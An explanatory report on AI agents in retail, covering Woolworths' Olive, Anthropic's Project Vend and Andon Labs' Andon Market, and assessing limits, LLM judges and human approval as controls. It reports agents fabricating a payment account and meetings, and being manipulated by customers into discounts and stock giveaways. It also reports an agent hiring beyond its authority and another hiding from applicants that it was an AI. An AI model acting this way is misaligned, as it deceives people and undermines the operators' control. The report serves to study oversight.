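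The published accounts differ on when the judges check Olive's answers. iTnews reports that they vet each answer before the customer sees it. ZenML's *Agentic Commerce Platform Powered by AI Shopping Assistant* (2026), a summary of a Woolworths presentation, describes them as a panel for testing Olive at scale, partly against data known to be correct. The technology director said the $25 basket would "fail the use case and immediately alert us", which sounds more like a test or an alarm than a block. A judge that only raises an alarm doesn't stop the shopper from receiving the wrong answer.

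In either arrangement, the judges can review far more conversations than people could. Reading half a million conversations a month at two minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, the work of about 100 full-time employees. The judges can also check things that a customer would probably miss when approving her basket, such as whether a product description leaves out a food-safety warning.

These judges are not a form of human sign-off, which makes a person responsible for a particular decision and lets that person question the rule as well as apply it. A judge that compares an answer with the retailer's data won't catch mistakes in the data. If the price file lists a $5 loaf at $4, the number cruncher will confirm that two loaves cost $8. The judges that rely on language models may also misinterpret the same things as Olive.

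For a proposed refund, the judges could reasonably check the arithmetic and the returns deadline, but suspected fraud would still need a person.

There is little evidence that all this works. ZenML's summary credits the new Olive with higher sales and larger baskets but gives no figures, and it describes a launch to staff, who may not shop like other customers. An error rate from the judges would better show whether customers get correct answers.

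According to the same summary, non-technical employees at Woolworths built about 9,000 agents within weeks or months. If each agent needed two hours of an owner's time a month, overseeing them all would take more than 100 people working full time. Most of the agents probably do minor tasks, but the public information about judges and approval covers only Olive.

### Project Vend: a shop that lost money

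In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

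Claudius was good at finding suppliers. It quickly located two sellers of Dutch products when somebody asked for a Dutch chocolate milk. But it made several kinds of mistake that would have sunk an ordinary shop, as Anthropic describes:

- **Prices below cost.** An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's biggest loss came from buying a large batch and selling them for less.
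- **Discounts.** Customers talked it into numerous discount codes and some free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.
- **Missed profit.** A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
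- **Invented facts.** For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It stopped after generating an explanation that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

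Claudius's notes from that day recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. An investigator who used those notes as the audit trail would have concluded that the meeting happened, but could have found the error by checking the security team's calendar.

Claudius had no way to pay a supplier, so people controlled the purchases throughout, but the shop still bought the loss-making cubes. This shows that having a person in the purchasing process is of little use unless that person's job includes refusing bad purchases. It doesn't show that a retailer's reviewer would have missed the problem, because Andon Labs' staff were there to let the experiment run.

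### Project Vend: procedures, tools and an AI boss

In the second phase described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. The researchers moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They gave it a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers and a way to collect payment before ordering. The stock system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item.

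According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research an unfamiliar product's price and delivery time before giving a quote. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. The researchers imposed this requirement through the prompt, so the model could still ignore it.

The researchers made so many changes together that nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of haggling, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had stayed the same.

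The researchers also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, and told it to approve or refuse financial requests. Its results were mixed:

| Measure | After Seymour Cash arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment | More than 100 refused, about eight times as many approved |

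Refunds may have offset the savings from fewer discounts. A 25% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a full refund costs $20, so one extra refund cancels the savings from four fewer discounts. Anthropic doesn't publish the totals in dollars, but it suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour Cash. A retailer that caps only discounts could see the same shift to refunds, so it would do better to cap the total value an agent can give away in discounts, refunds, credits and free goods.

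Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". A fixed limit would have been a cheaper and more consistent way to approve payments. Another agent, added to design and order custom clothing, worked better, probably because it had a separate job.

Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. A US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures, but the agents dropped the plan only because another employee happened to know this and told them. An ordinary spending cap would not have blocked the contract, since the shop would have owed only $60 if the price had risen to 80 cents.

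When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

In the worst lapse, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive. This happened during a vote on a name for the new manager. One of Mihir's colleagues claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". The researchers had to step in after Claudius's announcement. In a shop where the chief executive approves discounts, this mistake would have let a customer approve his own. A retailer should take a reviewer's identity from a login that the agent can't change.

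Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Like Anthropic's employees, they were looking for weaknesses and had plenty of time. Ordinary shoppers would probably succeed less often, but a retailer with millions of customers will have some who are just as determined.

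### Andon Market

For their next experiment, Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease for a real shop on a busy street in San Francisco. They gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open the shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and could see the shop through security cameras.

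Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026, selling books, candles, games and prints. Customers picked up a corded telephone and told Luna what they wanted to buy.

Luna had wide powers and few visible limits. In *On Running a Real Business*, a text on the shop's website, Luna states that nobody approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, or its changes to staff schedules, in advance. Luna also writes that if the shop fails, "it's my failure". That sentence, written by a language model, has no legal or practical effect. The founders signed the lease, their company employs the staff, and they would have to deal with the creditors.

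Luna advertised jobs online and interviewed people by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, explaining that doing so would "likely deter good applicants". A standard disclosure in every job advert would have solved the problem without relying on the agent's judgement.

People made the final decisions on employment, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report adds that the company's staff decide personnel matters and arrange workers' pay if Luna cancels a shift. In effect, the staff had to approve each hire, but none of these accounts describes them rejecting someone Luna had chosen. The arrangement clearly protected the workers' wages, although it is harder to judge whether it improved the choice of workers.

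The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. By late April the shop had closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone to work, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale, bought too many kinds of scented candle, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to work on the shopfront.

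In June two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't sell them because nobody had authorised the employee to accept any form of payment. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent them payment links that didn't work, and the mugs they eventually received were broken. Andon Labs had given Luna control of every sale and had kept no other way to sell when it failed.

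### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but stopped applying it. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash*, citing TIME, says Luna replied "no worries" to late staff 27 times. The Next Web reports that Luna also issued warnings and arranged extra training.

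Andon Labs' staff raised the matter by asking Luna to find its own policy and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs then checked the legal and ethical implications and dismissed the employee.

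The people who approved the recommendation had also prompted it and had turned down a milder one, so their approval was hardly an independent check, even though on paper it counted as human sign-off for a high-risk action. A retailer in the same position should have someone else review the case and should record that a manager started it. Otherwise the idea would appear in the log to have come from the agent, and the manager could avoid answering for it.

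The dismissal may well have been fair. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. In this case the agent's weakness was letting a clear problem continue, which was also unfair to colleagues who came to work on time.

### How much Andon Market can show

The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. After five months its balance was $61,186, according to LobsterBlog. That is a fall of about $38,800, slightly more than five months' rent at the $7,500 a month given in the Ukrainian summary. Because the shop also had to pay for wages, stock and computing, the balance probably leaves out some costs, so it is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

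In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders had said that a profit within three months was unlikely. A visitor from SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. One clerk described Luna as a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off, but also said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist.

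That remark makes it hard to attribute the successes or failures to Luna alone. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs, which in September began offering others the platform it uses to run businesses with agents. Unusual mistakes bring such a company attention that they wouldn't bring a supermarket, which may explain why so many of them are public.

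### Which failures the rules would have stopped

The mistakes at Woolworths, Anthropic and Andon Labs had different causes, and only some of them come within reach of a limit or an approval:

| Failure | Would a limit in software stop it? | Would a person's approval stop it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive's wrong prices | No | Only by checking every answer | Current price data |
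| Olive's remarks about its mother | No | No | A review of old scripts before each upgrade |
| Tungsten cubes sold below cost | Yes, a minimum price | Yes, if the reviewer checks the margin | Cost data for every item |
| Repeated discounts and free goods | Yes, a cap on their total value | Yes, with a stricter reviewer than Seymour Cash | Clear rules on who qualifies |
| Invented payment account | Yes, if software fills in the account number | Unlikely, unless someone compares the numbers | Matching orders with money received |
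| Onion contract | Yes, if the agent may use only approved contract types | Yes, if the reviewer knows the law | Legal advice |
| 1,000 toilet-seat covers | Yes, a limit on quantity | Probably | Typical order sizes |
| Shifts with no staff | No | No | A daily check of the rota |
| Unused attendance policy | No | No | A monthly attendance report |

Limits work best on the mistakes that cost Project Vend money. A rule against selling items for less than the shop paid would have prevented the losses on the cubes, provided the software had a record of the purchase price. Claudius often set prices without that information in the first phase, so the shop needed the data before it could enforce such a rule. The shop could also have required approval for discounts above a threshold, as Target does for price matches.

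Spending caps are less useful than they seem. The onion contract and the toilet-seat covers were both cheap, and a cap low enough to catch them would have delayed much of the shop's ordinary trade. Limits on what kind of contract an agent can make, or how many of an item it can order, would have caught them without that delay.

A record could have shortened several of these failures, though it would not have prevented any of them. If someone had compared each day's orders with the money in the real account, they would have found the invented account within a day. Attendance data showed 17 late arrivals, but nobody acted on the count until Andon Labs' staff raised it.

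It's harder to say what a more capable model would have fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably researched prices better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, but it also received better tools at the same time. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad deals came from training that makes models eager to please, and a more capable model with the same training might still give in to a persistent customer. Luna, which ran on an even later model, lost the rota the day after the shop opened.

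The policy check and the reviewer don't catch the lost rota or the unused attendance policy, because both controls start when an agent proposes an action, and here the agent failed to propose one. τ-bench wouldn't reveal this weakness either, because each of its tasks begins with a customer's request. A shop also needs scheduled checks for work that should have happened. For example, ordinary software could look for unassigned shifts for the next day at six every evening, and phone the owner if it finds one.
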